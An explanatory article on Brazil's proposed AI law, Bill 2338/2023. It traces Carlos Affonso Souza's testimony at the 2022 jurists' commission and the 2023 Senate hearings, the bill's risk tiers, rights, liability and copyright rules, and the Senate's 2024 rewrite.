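# Carlos Affonso Souza on Bill 2338/2023 and Brazil's risk-based framework for artificial intelligence

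## From the jurists' draft to the bill of May 2023

Bill 2338/2023 is Brazil's proposed general law on artificial intelligence. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Federal Senate, introduced it in May 2023 from a draft that a commission of legal experts had finished five months earlier. The bill classifies AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans a few uses, imposes heavy duties on a longer list of uses, and gives rights to people affected by AI. The Senate passed a rewritten version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. Carlos Affonso Souza, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, spoke at public hearings before the draft and again on the bill, so readers can compare his testimony with the text at two stages.

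Souza's field is civil law and, within it, the law of technology. *Professores convidados* (2022), a list of lecturers from the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio (ITS Rio), names him as the institute's co-founder and director. According to the same list, he took his master's degree and doctorate at the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ) and teaches there and at the city's Catholic university. The World Economic Forum's profile page, *Carlos Affonso Souza*, also lists a visiting professorship at the University of Ottawa and a fellowship at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, and RioMarket's *Carlos Affonso Souza* mentions a column for the news site UOL and a partnership in a law firm. He also contributed to the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law that sets out rights and principles for the internet in Brazil. In *Notes on the creation and impacts of Brazil's Internet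 Bill of Rights*, Souza, Steibel and Lemos (2017) recalled that the Ministry of Justice invited a group of experts, "including some of the authors", to design the online consultation behind that law. According to Souza's biography in the lawyers' directory Chambers, he helped coordinate the research team that supported the consultations on the Marco Civil and on the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law of 2018.

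### Why the Senate wanted a new draft

The Senate already had an AI bill from the Chamber of Deputies. On 29 September 2021 the Chamber approved Deputy Eduardo Bismarck's Bill 21/2020 by 413 votes to 15, as the law firm TozziniFreire reported in *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian "Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2021). The Chamber passed a substitute text that fully replaced the original wording. It was by Deputy Luísa Canziani, the bill's rapporteur, who was charged with reporting on the bill and proposing its text.

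That text, reproduced in full by the Câmara dos Deputados (2023), has ten articles, most of them principles and guidelines. Under Article 6, public authorities were to make AI-specific rules only when "absolutely necessary", leave those rules to each sector's regulator, and keep intervention proportionate to concrete risks. The Chamber's bill was therefore already risk-based in name, but it had no list of banned or high-risk uses, no compulsory impact assessment for AI systems, no central supervisor and no fines.

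Article 6 of Bill 21/2020 made fault-based liability the default, so victims would have to prove that the defendant was careless or meant the harm. The bill kept strict liability for harm to consumers, who would have to prove only the harm and its connection with the defendant's activity. In those cases, each company would be liable only for its actual part in the event.

Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), in a technical note for a coalition of digital-rights groups, objected that the Chamber had rushed the bill through under its urgency procedure without broad public participation. They also objected to the fault rule, because a victim can hardly prove carelessness when a system's workings are obscure even to its developers. The second objection is a fair criticism of the default rule, but they overlook the consumer exception, which would have covered many everyday disputes.

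In February 2022 the Senate joined Bill 21/2020 to two AI bills of its own. On 17 February, Pacheco created a Commission of Jurists to draft one replacement for all three (Senado Federal, 2022). Pacheco (2023), in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, gave technical quality as the reason. *Artificial intelligence in Brazil the committee of jurists episode*, by the Brazilian research institute IRIS, describes the commission as a way to slow a process the Chamber had rushed, while Azevedo and colleagues present it as an answer to the criticism. Both explanations are plausible, since a body of specialists served either purpose.

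The Commission had eighteen members. Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva of the Superior Court of Justice chaired it, and Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. Souza was not a member. The digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede welcomed the Commission in an open letter but complained that it lacked diversity. The Commission started work in March with a term of 120 days, which the Senate extended by another 120 in July, according to the chair's account in a Senado Federal document. By the end it had heard more than seventy experts and received 102 written submissions, and the Senate's legislative advisers had studied AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries.

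### Souza before the Commission

The last day of public hearings, 13 May 2022, opened with civil liability and closed with Panel 12, on codes of ethics, impact assessments and regulatory sandboxes (where companies test new products under a regulator's supervision). Souza spoke first on that panel, by video link, representing UERJ and ITS Rio. Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) lists him as "Carlos Affonso" and includes a full transcript of his speech.

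Souza began his speech with Brazil's two decades of regulating the internet, which he argued had shown that a new technology does not necessarily call for a new law. He preferred a toolbox of instruments for different sectors and moments. He and his colleagues had already written in 2017 that a whole new set of rules "is not the best answer every time a new technology comes along", though they went on to defend legislation that protects fundamental rights. But he ended the speech by hoping that the debate would help build both a legal framework for AI and a wider regulatory one. The one thing he praised in Bill 21/2020 was Article 7, item VII, which ties regulation to innovation by encouraging sandboxes, impact analyses and self-regulation by sector.

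Most of the speech concerned two demands. Souza wanted rules that fit Brazilian circumstances. Citing the Indian legal scholar Chinmayi Arun, he warned against tools designed for other societies. An application that does not run on cheap devices is little use to much of the population, and a public body that buys a system only the vendor understands becomes dependent on the vendor. He therefore wanted impact assessments to lead to changes in the tool rather than remain abstract exercises.

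He also wanted AI ethics principles put into practice, after at least five years in which companies, governments and universities had published declarations on the subject. He proposed that an impact report should map a system's benefits, identify the values and interests at stake, address reliability, security and transparency, and above all identify risks. The state could set an example through its own purchasing. São Paulo's metro, for example, had wanted an AI system for preventive maintenance of its tracks and found nothing ready-made. It used a "technology order", a type of public contract in Brazil's innovation law, and set up a multidisciplinary team to judge the results, with an independent council of experts to assess how the tool would be applied.

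Souza took no position that afternoon on which uses the law should ban, who should be liable for harm or who should supervise. Other speakers had taken positions on these questions that morning. Anderson Schreiber, also of UERJ, criticized the fault rule in Bill 21/2020. He pointed out that Brazil's Civil Code already imposes strict liability on activities of more than ordinary risk, and said that a single regime for every use of AI made no more sense than one for every medical technique. Estela Aranha, a member of the Commission, worried about leaving supervision to sectoral regulators when only ten sectors of the economy had one. Her colleague Fabrício da Mota Alves cited the Marco Civil as a warning. He thought it a magnificent law with a defective system of sanctions, because it named no body to apply them.

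The Commission's draft requires impact assessments for high-risk systems, provides for sandboxes and imposes extra duties on public bodies. Souza had argued for measures of each kind, but there is little evidence that his speech was the cause. Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), which the Commission delivered on 6 December 2022, attributes the prominence of impact assessments to American and European regulatory practice. It credits the warning against transplanting foreign law to specialists at an international seminar in June, a month after Souza spoke.

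### Sorting systems by risk

Pacheco's bill, which is based on that draft, has 45 articles. It divides "AI agents", the businesses and public bodies responsible for AI, into suppliers and operators (Article 4). A supplier develops a system, or has one developed, to market it or use it in its own service. An operator uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit. If a bank refuses someone a personal loan based on a credit-scoring system it bought from a scoring company, the company is the supplier and the bank is the operator. A bank that built the system itself would be both.

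Before any system goes on the market or into service, its supplier must carry out a preliminary assessment and classify the risk (Article 13). The supplier must keep a record of the assessment even if it classifies the system below high risk. The supervisory authority can later reclassify the system, order a fuller assessment and punish a supplier whose preliminary assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue.

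The same article requires suppliers of general-purpose systems to include the purposes they indicate for them, which is the bill's only rule on such systems. Kalil observes in *Antropologia da regulação algorítmica* that the jurists started drafting before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Within weeks of the bill's introduction, The Brazilian Report's *For experts, AI regulation bill is born dated* reported the complaint that the bill was therefore already out of date.

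The top tier is excessive risk. Article 14 bans three uses outright:

- subliminal techniques that lead people to behave in ways harmful to their health or safety, or contrary to the foundations of the law;
- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a group, such as those linked to age or disability, to the same effect;
- universal scoring of people by public authorities, on their social behaviour or personality, to decide access to goods, services and public policies in an illegitimate or disproportionate way.

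Article 15 covers continuous remote biometric identification in public places, such as police cameras that match faces as people pass. Police may use it only if a specific federal law allows it and a judge authorises it in connection with an individual prosecution. The bill also limits it to crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, searches for victims or missing people, and crimes in progress.

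Article 17 lists fourteen high-risk uses, which are permitted but carry the heaviest duties. They are safety devices in critical infrastructure; education and training; hiring and managing workers; determining eligibility for public or private essential services; credit rating; dispatching emergency services; the administration of justice; autonomous vehicles that could injure people; health care; biometric identification; assessing individuals' risk of offending; analysing large crime datasets; investigations by administrative authorities; and migration and border control. The authority can add to the list under Article 18, using criteria such as the scale of use, the harm a system could do and how hard that harm would be to reverse. It must first consult the public and any sector regulator, and analyse the impact of the change.

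Credit scoring of individuals is item V on the list, so the scoring company in the loan case has no real choice about its product's risk grade, however accurate the product is. The ban on social scoring does not apply to the company because it covers only public authorities.

Article 19 imposes basic duties on every AI agent, whatever the risk tier. These include being open about the use of AI in dealings with people, taking measures against discriminatory bias in data, complying with data protection law, properly separating training and test data, and keeping information secure. Article 31 also requires agents to report serious incidents. For high-risk systems, Article 20 requires technical documentation, automatic logs, tests of accuracy and robustness, means of explaining results, and human supervisors who can override or stop the system. Under Article 21, public bodies must also hold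 a consultation and a hearing before they use a high-risk system, and must abandon it if they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks found.

The algorithmic impact assessment in Articles 22 to 26 is the largest of the high-risk duties. A functionally independent team with technical, scientific and legal knowledge must record the system's foreseeable risks and its benefits, the likelihood and severity of harm, the tests done and the risk that remains after mitigation. The agents must repeat the assessment throughout the system's life and publish the conclusions, except for trade secrets. In the loan case, the authority would receive the assessment, and the public part would go into an open database (Article 43). The bill places these duties on both suppliers and operators without dividing the work between them, so the bank and the scoring company would have to settle by contract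 who does what.

### The rights of affected persons

In the Senado Federal report, the Commission said it aimed to reconcile risk-based regulation with rights-based regulation. The bill sets duties according to a system's risk tier. It also gives rights to the "affected person", and the stronger ones depend on how a decision affects that person, even if the system is not on the high-risk list.

| Right | Article | When it applies |
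|---|---|---|
| Information before contracting or using a system | 7 | Every system |
| Explanation of a decision, recommendation or prediction | 8 | Every system, on request |
| Fair treatment and correction of discriminatory bias | 12 | Every system |
| Privacy and protection of personal data | 5 and 9 | Every system, under data protection law |
| Contesting a result and asking for its review | 9 | Results with relevant legal effects or a significant impact on the person's interests |
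| Human intervention or review | 10 | The same results, unless human review is demonstrably impossible |
| Significant human involvement and a final human decision | 11 | Impacts that are irreversible or hard to reverse, or decisions that may endanger life or physical integrity |

The loan applicant should know before signing anything that software takes part in the decision, what kinds of personal data it uses and who operates it. After a refusal, the applicant can ask for a free explanation. The bank has fifteen days to answer, which it can extend once by another fifteen, and must give the main factors in the decision, the data and their source and, where appropriate, the weight of each criterion. If the answer shows an unpaid debt that the applicant settled years ago, the applicant can have the entry corrected. Since the refusal of a loan often affects a person's interests significantly,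 the applicant can probably also contest the result and ask for a human to review it.

Article 11 is unlikely to help, because a bank can usually reverse a refusal, but Article 12 might. If the system marks down everyone from certain neighbourhoods and this mainly affects Black applicants, the criterion counts as indirect discrimination unless the bank can show a reasonable and legitimate justification. A bank that explains its decision, corrects the file and reviews the case can still refuse the loan for a sound reason.

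### Liability, supervision and fines

Article 27 requires a supplier or operator whose system causes harm to repair it in full, however autonomous the system. For high-risk and excessive-risk systems, liability is strict, and each agent is liable to the extent of its part in the harm. For all other systems, Pacheco's text presumes fault, and the defendant must prove that it was not at fault. Article 28 exempts agents from liability if they prove that they did not put the system into circulation, use it or profit from it, or that the harm came exclusively from the victim or a third party, or from an external event beyond their control. The Consumer Protection Code continues to govern consumer relations (Article 29).

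If the wrongly recorded debt cost the applicant money, such as a lost deposit on a flat, the applicant would have to prove the loss and its connection with the refusal, but not that anyone was careless. The bank might blame whoever supplied the faulty record. That defence works only if the supplier was the sole cause of the loss, and a bank that chose to rely on the score would find that hard to show. If credit scoring were not on the high-risk list, the bank could avoid liability under this article by proving that it took proper care.

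For consumer loans, this differs less from Bill 21/2020 than it seems to, because that bill also made companies strictly liable to consumers. The change is greater for people who are not consumers. If a screening program wrongly rejected a job applicant, the applicant would not have to prove fault under the 2023 bill, as they normally would have under Bill 21/2020.

Under Article 32 of the bill, the executive "designates" a competent authority to act as supervisor. The article creates no agency and names no existing one, although The Brazilian Report described a new agency linked to the president's office. The authority would issue detailed rules, investigate and impose penalties. It would also coordinate with sector regulators (Article 34), which for a bank means the Central Bank. This addresses Aranha's worry about sectors without a regulator. It only partly addresses Alves's, because the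 law would have an enforcer but Congress would vote without knowing which one. The loan applicant could petition the authority if the bank did not resolve a complaint in time.

Penalties under Article 36 range from a warning to temporary or permanent suspension of the system. The authority can also forbid the use of particular databases. Fines for a company can reach 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil in the previous year, net of taxes, with a cap of R$50 million per infraction (about US$10 million at the time). Fines can reach the cap once group revenue is R$2.5 billion. A lender with R$1 billion in revenue would risk a fine of up to R$20 million, while a bank with R$50 billion would risk up to R$50 million, or 0.1% of its revenue. For a large bank, suspension of its scoring system could well be a more serious threat than a fine. A fined bank would still have to compensate the applicant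 in full.

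## Souza's Senate testimony of October 2023

In 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee on AI (CTIA) and gave it 120 days to examine the jurists' proposal and any related bills. The committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, called a public hearing for 26 October on the "central aspects" of regulation, and Souza was one of ten speakers. Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2023) lists him as a consultant to the Brazilian Internet Association (Abranet), a trade body. It also lists eleven senators as absent, including the committee's chair.

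Souza had addressed the Commission of Jurists in 2022 for his university and ITS Rio. This time he spoke for Abranet, whose industry had a stake in the bill. The association, founded in 1996, had more than 400 members, including internet access providers, content companies and financial technology firms. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), he expressly attributed his call for national coordination to Abranet's recent positions. He introduced most of his comments on the bill's wording with "it seems to me", so it is hard to tell which of these views he also held as a scholar.

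### AI as the rule

Souza began by saying that AI would change logistics, maintenance, production, content and retail, rather than being a sector of its own. He said "AI company" would soon mean little because every company would be one, and a firm without AI would look as strange as a firm without the internet does now. He wanted public authorities to treat AI as the norm in all their work on it, including regulation.

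Senator Marcos Pontes, who chaired most of the session, had already called AI a cross-cutting technology. He concluded that a single agency would struggle because it could not have expertise in every field and would interfere with existing regulators, so he preferred a council of those regulators. Cynthia Picolo, director of the research organisation Lapin, agreed that sector regulators know their fields best, but expected fragmented rules unless a central body coordinated them. Souza's premise is compatible with either arrangement, and he did not choose between them.

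The premise bears more clearly on costs. Pacheco's text imposes basic governance duties on everyone who uses an AI system professionally, whatever the risk. If Souza's forecast is right, those duties would eventually apply to almost every business in Brazil, including a bakery that uses software to predict bread sales. Article 32 lets the authority set different conditions for small firms and startups, but the authority decides how much relief to give.

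### The affected person

Souza first criticized the bill's term for the people it gives rights to, "people affected by artificial intelligence systems". He thought it made being affected sound exceptional, when AI would affect everyone several times a day. He considered the LGPD's term for its rights holders, "data subject", much more neutral and offered it as a model, but he did not propose a specific replacement.

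The drafters seem to have shared his premise. In the attached justification, Pacheco describes the person the bill protects as someone AI already affects daily through content recommendations, advertising, credit checks and decisions about public benefits.

If Congress replaced the phrase for this person throughout the text and kept the same scope, no right would change. A refused loan applicant could still ask for an explanation, correct the file and contest the result. Other phrases in the text, such as "relevant legal effects", set the conditions for the stronger rights.

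However, a careless choice of term could change the scope. Article 4 defines eight terms, but "affected person" is not among them, so the ordinary meaning of "affected" determines who can ask for an explanation. The LGPD's term, "data subject", would not work because it means the person to whom personal data refer. A self-driving car can hit a pedestrian without holding any personal data about them, and a hospital might train a model on the records of a former patient who never encounters its results. "User" would be worse, because the user of a credit score is the bank, not the person being scored.

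Souza's point is more persuasive as a warning about interpretation. A company might argue that "affected" means "harmed", and that a customer who got a loan on poor terms therefore has no right to an explanation. That reading would be strained, because Article 8 covers any decision, prediction or recommendation. Congress could rule it out by adding a definition, without changing the name.

Marcela Mattiuzzo's criticism of the same chapter had more practical weight. She spoke for Ibrac, an institute that studies competition, consumer affairs and international trade. She accepted risk-based regulation, but objected that the chapter gave people the same rights whatever a system's level of risk, with no guidance on how to adapt them. She believed no other country had created specific rights for people affected by AI.

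Estela Aranha, a member of the Commission of Jurists who by then advised the Ministry of Justice, defended the design. She argued that the European Union could leave such rights out of its AI Act because its data protection regulation already provided many of them, including human review. Brazil had no equivalent set of guarantees. She said the rights were general, but what they required in practice should be proportionate to the effect on the person. For instance, if an algorithm sets a platform worker's pay, the worker must be able to know how much they will earn from a job.

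Mattiuzzo overstated her case a little, since the bill reserves contestation and human review for results that matter to the person. Her objection does hold for the right to an explanation, which has no such threshold. Read literally, Article 8 would let a viewer ask a streaming service why it recommended a film, and the service would have to answer for free. Companies could face more such requests as AI becomes more common, so Souza's forecast strengthens Mattiuzzo's argument. Congress could limit Article 8 to results with a significant effect and still protect Aranha's platform worker.

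### Suppliers, operators and foundation models

Souza also criticised the bill's wording on the businesses that carry the duties. Like the bill, the LGPD has two roles: the controller, who decides how to use personal data, and the operator, who processes them on the controller's behalf. He said authorities and companies had received the LGPD's structure well, but he doubted that two roles were enough for AI, where different organisations may develop, train, customise, sell and maintain a product.

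He was thinking especially of foundation models, general models on which other firms build many different applications. He named GPT, Llama and Stable Diffusion, and asked what role their developers should have and how the categories "supplier" and "operator" would cover them. He did not suggest a third category or what duties it should carry.

Adriana Rollo, of the International Association of Artificial Intelligence (I2AI), had raised related problems earlier in the hearing. "Operator" already means something else in the LGPD, so a company could be an operator under one law but not the other. She also wanted a separate category for developers, who might have left the chain of distribution by the time a system caused harm.

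Rollo's example of a useful product is a good test of the definitions. A Brazilian startup had built a system that reads medical reports to shorten the wait between a breast cancer diagnosis and treatment. Suppose such a firm adapts a general language model from a large developer and sells the result, under its own brand, to a private clinic. The system misreads a report and ranks the patient as a low priority, so her treatment starts three months late.

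| Question under the 2023 text | Model developer | Firm that adapts the model | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which role does it have? | Supplier, if the model counts as an "AI system" | Supplier of the product | Operator |
| Must it classify the risk beforehand? | Yes, for the purposes it indicates | Yes, and health care makes the product high risk | No |
| Must it meet the basic governance duties? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
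| Must it meet the high-risk duties, including the impact assessment? | Only if it indicates a high-risk purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Is its liability strict? | Open to dispute | Yes | Yes |

The two categories fit the firm and the clinic well, since the firm is plainly a supplier and the clinic is plainly an operator. The patient would probably ask the clinic for an explanation. The bill does not specify which agent must answer, but its rules on prior information and on petitions to the authority both suggest that the operator must. Article 11 also requires a human to make the final decision, because a delay in cancer treatment can endanger the patient's life.

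The developer's position is less certain. The bill defines an AI system as one designed to infer how to reach a given set of objectives and to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A model that customers can query online probably fits this definition. A developer that only publishes the model's files could argue that it released a component, and that the firm created the system when it built its product. Giving the model away would not exempt the developer, since the definition of a supplier includes those who charge nothing.

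Under Article 13's rule on general-purpose systems, even if the developer is a supplier, its duties depend on what it says its model is for. If it advertises the model for reading medical reports, it has indicated a high-risk use and must carry out an impact assessment. If it advertises a writing assistant and does not mention medicine, it can record a lower risk without carrying one out, although the authority may later reclassify the model. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to describe their models vaguely.

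Article 20 requires the firm to document the decisions made in building the system and to check the data for bias, but the model's developer chose most of that data and may keep it secret. The bill requires agents responsible for high-risk systems to give operators general information about the model, but it has no matching rule for a developer whose model is not high risk. The firm would therefore have to obtain the information by contract, and a small startup has little power to demand it from a large developer.

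The bill also does not say how much someone must adapt a system to become a supplier. The firm that retrains a model for oncology has plainly developed something. The clinic might also become a supplier if it adjusts the product using its own patient records, because the definition covers systems that an organisation develops for its own services.

If the patient sues, she does not have to prove that the firm or the clinic was careless. The developer would argue that its general model was not a high-risk system, so it should escape liability if it can prove that it took proper care. She would reply that the harm came from a high-risk medical product to which the developer contributed. Article 27 does not explain how to classify such a component. Souza was therefore right that the two roles were inadequate for foundation models. The text could apply to the developers of these models, but it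 did not settle their obligations to the firms that depend on them.

### The arguments over risk tiers and liability

Souza did not criticize the risk tiers or the liability rule at this hearing. He had said he would try to avoid subjects others had covered, so his silence does not show that he approved of either. The following May, ITS Rio's *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) asked the Senate to abandon risk grades fixed in advance. This was the institute's position, and it went well beyond anything Souza had said for Abranet.

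Rollo did criticize both. She objected that the high-risk list covered whole fields, such as health, education and the administration of justice, regardless of what a system did there. In her view, the breast cancer product carried "zero risk", yet the bill would treat it as high risk. A robot that drives through crops looking for pests might also count as an autonomous vehicle. She wanted sector specialists to assign the risk case by case.

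She was right that the health category is broad, since Article 17 covers "applications in the area of health" without further limits. A program that orders bandages would arguably fall within it. But her main example undercuts her argument. She cited research linking delays in breast cancer treatment to high mortality, so a system that can put a patient in the wrong place in the queue carries risk. The crop robot is also a weaker example than it sounds, because the bill lists autonomous vehicles only when they could injure people.

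Leonardo Parentoni, a law professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, argued for regulating specific applications within each sector. He also proposed that the law be stricter the more a system replaces human decisions. Under this approach, a phone assistant may recommend a restaurant that pays for the recommendation, because the user still decides where to eat, but the law should forbid a similar deal that steers a surgical robot. He thought it senseless to hold someone liable for a system that reads a medical image and only makes suggestions to a doctor.

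Parentoni's test works for restaurants, but it is less convincing in a busy clinic. A doctor who works down a list sorted by software may not reach the patient at the bottom for weeks, even though the doctor formally makes every decision. The bill addresses part of this problem by requiring human supervisors of high-risk systems to know that people tend to trust automatic results too much.

Aranha answered the health examples by pointing to the United States, which she described as more liberal about regulation. Its Food and Drug Administration still asks makers of AI medical devices where their data came from, whether the data are representative, how the device performs in clinically relevant conditions and when humans supervise it. She argued that the bill's high-risk requirements were therefore not unusual. Her comparison supports strict rules for diagnostic tools, but it doesn't answer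 Rollo's stronger objection, which was to applying the same rules to every program in a hospital.

Others at the hearing disagreed over whether the risk tiers should be looser or stricter. Ana Carla Bliacheriene, a professor at the University of São Paulo, described the bill as regulation based on fear and punishment. She said the drafters had skipped the usual steps of risk analysis, such as collecting data and measuring the risks, and she wanted the courts taken off the high-risk list so that judges could use AI to clear their backlog. Fernanda Rodrigues of IRIS wanted the bill to prohibit more uses of AI, arguing that predictive policing and facial recognition for public security did too much harm to Black Brazilians to be permitted.

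Rollo asked why the ordinary fault rule should not apply to AI when the Civil Code, the LGPD and consumer law already provided remedies. She said nobody sues the knife maker Tramontina after a stabbing. The comparison is poor, because a knife used in a stabbing works as its maker intended, while the clinic's software did not. The bill already exempts a supplier who proves that a third party was the sole cause of the harm.

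Her argument about contracts between businesses is better. Two companies can negotiate who bears a loss, and a startup that sells to a large hospital group may be the weaker party. The bill makes no exception for them. Strict liability does more for the patient, who negotiated nothing and cannot inspect the software, though patients of private clinics would often have that protection already under consumer law.

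### A Brazilian position

Souza, citing Abranet, also wanted the three branches of government to coordinate their work on artificial intelligence. The Senate had its committee, the executive had published the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, and the data protection authority, the ANPD, was consulting the public on a regulatory sandbox. Luís Roberto Barroso, president of the Supreme Federal Court, had recently called for tools to make judges more efficient. Brazil was about to host the G20, and Souza thought it should bring its own position to international negotiations, based on sustainability, diversity and the country's experience of involving many parts of society in technology policy.

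Events at the hearing bore out his concern. Rodrigo Badaró, of the national council that oversees public prosecutors, announced that the council would consider its own recommendation on AI on 14 November, before Congress had settled the general law. The courts wanted to use more AI just as the bill proposed to classify its use in the administration of justice as high risk. These aims can coexist, but how to reconcile them still has to be worked out.

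Mattiuzzo said that Canada, South Korea and the European Union had worked on national strategies before or alongside their regulation, while Brazil's strategy still lacked concrete plans. If the Senate chose detailed rules over general principles, she said, it should align them with what the country wanted to achieve. Picolo responded to a common complaint in these hearings, that the bill did too little to create opportunities. She said that was a job for public policy, and that the law had to put principles, rights and accountability into effect.

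Souza did not say who should coordinate. Article 32 of the bill partly settled this, since it required the future authority to promote updating and implementing the national strategy. But an authority that the executive designates cannot set priorities for Congress or the courts, so his proposal would have needed a separate agreement among the three branches.

### Copyright and the Japanese approach

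Souza used his closing remarks to answer a question from a member of the public, Edissa Lília of São Paulo, about plans to protect artists whose work AI systems use without permission. He had recently returned from the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum in Japan and described two ideas debated there.

One was the "originator profile", a technical standard that a Japanese consortium was developing to identify content across the internet. Souza said it could help against disinformation and also identify copyrighted works that generative AI tools process. An illustrator could use it to show that a picture was hers, but whether a company may train a model on the picture would remain a legal question.

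The other idea, which he attributed to a Japanese minister, divides generative AI into two phases. In the training phase, a copyright exception lets developers use works to build their tools. In the second phase, when a tool makes new content available, the exception no longer protects that content. The audio failed as Souza was describing the legal consequence, but the contrast implies that the new content could infringe copyright. Under this approach, the illustrator could not object to the training, but she could act if the tool produced a copy of one of her characters.

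Article 42 of the bill resembles the first phase but adds conditions. It allows research bodies, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries to use automated text and data mining, the large-scale analysis of works to find patterns. The use must be necessary for its purpose and must not aim simply to reproduce the work, harm the owner's economic interests without justification or compete with the work's normal exploitation. Other organisations may do the same for "analytical activities" if they also had legitimate access to the works and do not communicate them to the public.

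An AI company could rely on that last provision to train a commercial image generator. The illustrator could answer that the generator competes with her by producing cheap substitutes for her drawings. On that reading, Article 42 protects her more than the two-phase approach does, because she could challenge the training even if no single image copied her work. The company would reply that the test is whether the mining competes with her existing drawings, and that new pictures in a similar style do not. The text does not settle the dispute and has no rule on payment.

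Souza said that Article 42 needed deeper discussion and that Brazil should take part in the global debate. He did not recommend that Brazil copy Japan. Bliacheriene, answering the same question, thought that copyright belonged in a separate law with its own round of hearings, not in a general AI law.

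## How the Senate rewrote the bill in 2024

On 24 April 2024, six months after Souza spoke for Abranet, the CTIA's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, released his first substitute text. It drew on ten bills, and experts had until 9 May to comment, according to KLA Advogados' *Senate commission presents substitute for artificial intelligence act*. Gomes filed a formal report in June, and the committee held three more days of hearings in early July. Its chair, Carlos Viana, said on 4 July that he hoped for a vote in the week of the 15th (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024).

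Instead, the committee postponed the bill on 9 July, after Senator Marcos Rogério asked for a delay. The news site Brasil de Fato blamed lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), as well as resistance from the right. Gomes then went on leave for almost five months.

Gomes presented a new text with concessions to industry on 28 November and changed it again on 3 December. By then senators had proposed 198 amendments, of which he accepted 27 in full and more than fifty in part. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported that the committee approved the result on 5 December after a deal between the party blocs. The full Senate approved it on 10 December, after Gomes rejected all 31 amendments still pending and the parties withdrew their requests for separate votes. The Senate's procedural record for Pacheco's bill lists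 four senators who voted against it.

### Risk assessment and the high-risk list

Pacheco's text required suppliers to assess and classify every system before release. An AI agent "may" do so under Article 12 of the approved text. Gomes told the committee that he had turned a compulsory procedure into good practice to encourage economic freedom, according to Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). A firm that skips the assessment must still meet the duties for high-risk systems if its product is on the high-risk list, but the authority loses a written record it could have used to check a firm's claim that its product is not high risk.

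The fuller algorithmic impact assessment (Article 25) is still compulsory for high-risk systems. Six senators had asked for a lighter version, and Gomes removed what he considered excessive requirements. Developers and users of a system may now choose their own method, as long as they cover the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures against those risks, and how well the measures work.

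The bill still bans some uses (Article 13) and lists others as high risk (Article 14), but many entries changed. In *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, Zanatta and Rielli (2024) reviewed the committee's text five days before the floor vote. They work for Data Privacy Brasil, a research group that helped with the jurists' draft and supported the bill.

| Use of AI | 2023 bill | Approved text |
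|---|---|---|
| Credit rating of individuals | High risk | Not listed |
| Health | High risk for any application | High risk if it aids diagnosis or procedures and the danger to health is significant |
| Courts | High risk for the administration of justice in general | High risk if it helps judges establish facts or apply the law and endangers liberty or democracy; administrative tasks excluded |
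| Biometric identification | High risk in general | High risk if it aims to recognise emotions |
| Predicting whether someone will offend | High risk | Banned |
| Autonomous weapons | Not listed | Banned |
| Live facial recognition by police | Allowed only under a separate federal law and with a judge's authorisation | Banned, with four exceptions in the bill itself |

The narrower health entry addresses most of the complaint Adriana Rollo made in 2023. A program that orders bandages is no longer high risk, though software that decides how soon a cancer patient sees a doctor probably still is.

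The deletion of the credit entry matters more to ordinary people. Gomes did not explain it when he presented his final changes. The banks' federation, Febraban, sent a director to a July hearing and later backed the text, but that does not prove it asked for the deletion. The list still covers access to "essential" private services, and a refused borrower could argue that credit is one of them. A bank would reply that the 2023 bill listed credit separately from essential services, so the Senate must have meant to remove it.

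The Senate gave rights groups one of the two policing bans they wanted. It prohibited software that predicts an individual's crimes, but still allowed facial recognition for criminal investigations, searches for victims and missing people, crimes in progress, and the capture of fugitives. Data Privacy Brasil had opposed this use throughout 2024. The approved rule is looser than Pacheco's in one respect, since police would no longer have to wait for Congress to pass a second law before using it.

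The last big fight was over social media. The 2023 bill did not list the algorithms that select and spread posts, but a later draft classed the AI systems of internet applications as high risk. Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas asked Gomes to remove this entry, and he agreed in early December. He called it too generic and argued that a law on AI must never restrict free expression. He also removed threats to the democratic process, political pluralism and the integrity of information as grounds for adding new high-risk uses under Article 15.

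Rogério (2024) proposed a further safeguard, which became Article 77. It leaves it to separate legislation to regulate online content that may affect free expression, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend posts. Senator Randolfe Rodrigues said he would contest these changes on the floor, but they survived. As a result, the authority will find it hard to regulate recommendation systems under this law, even if evidence of harm grows.

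Gomes refused to close the rest of the list. He argued that a fixed list would go out of date and give firms in unlisted sectors an unfair advantage over competitors whose equally risky products were listed. Regulators may therefore add uses, though Article 16 now requires them to justify each addition more fully.

### Rights that now depend on the risk tier

The rights in the 2023 bill applied regardless of a system's risk tier. The Senate split them into two groups. Article 5 of its version gives everyone the right to know that they are dealing with AI, to privacy and data protection, and to freedom from unlawful discrimination. Article 6 reserves the rights to explanation, contestation and human review for people affected by high-risk systems.

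Senators Marcos Pontes, Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira had proposed amendments to Article 6, and Gomes accepted them in part. The split also addresses an objection Marcela Mattiuzzo raised in 2023, because a streaming service will not have to explain its film recommendations.

The remaining rights are weaker too. Trade secrets can limit an explanation, and a "reasonable" period that the authority will define replaces the fifteen-day deadline. Human review depends on the context, the risks and the state of the technology. The approved list of rights also lacks the 2023 guarantee that a human makes the final decision when someone's life is in danger.

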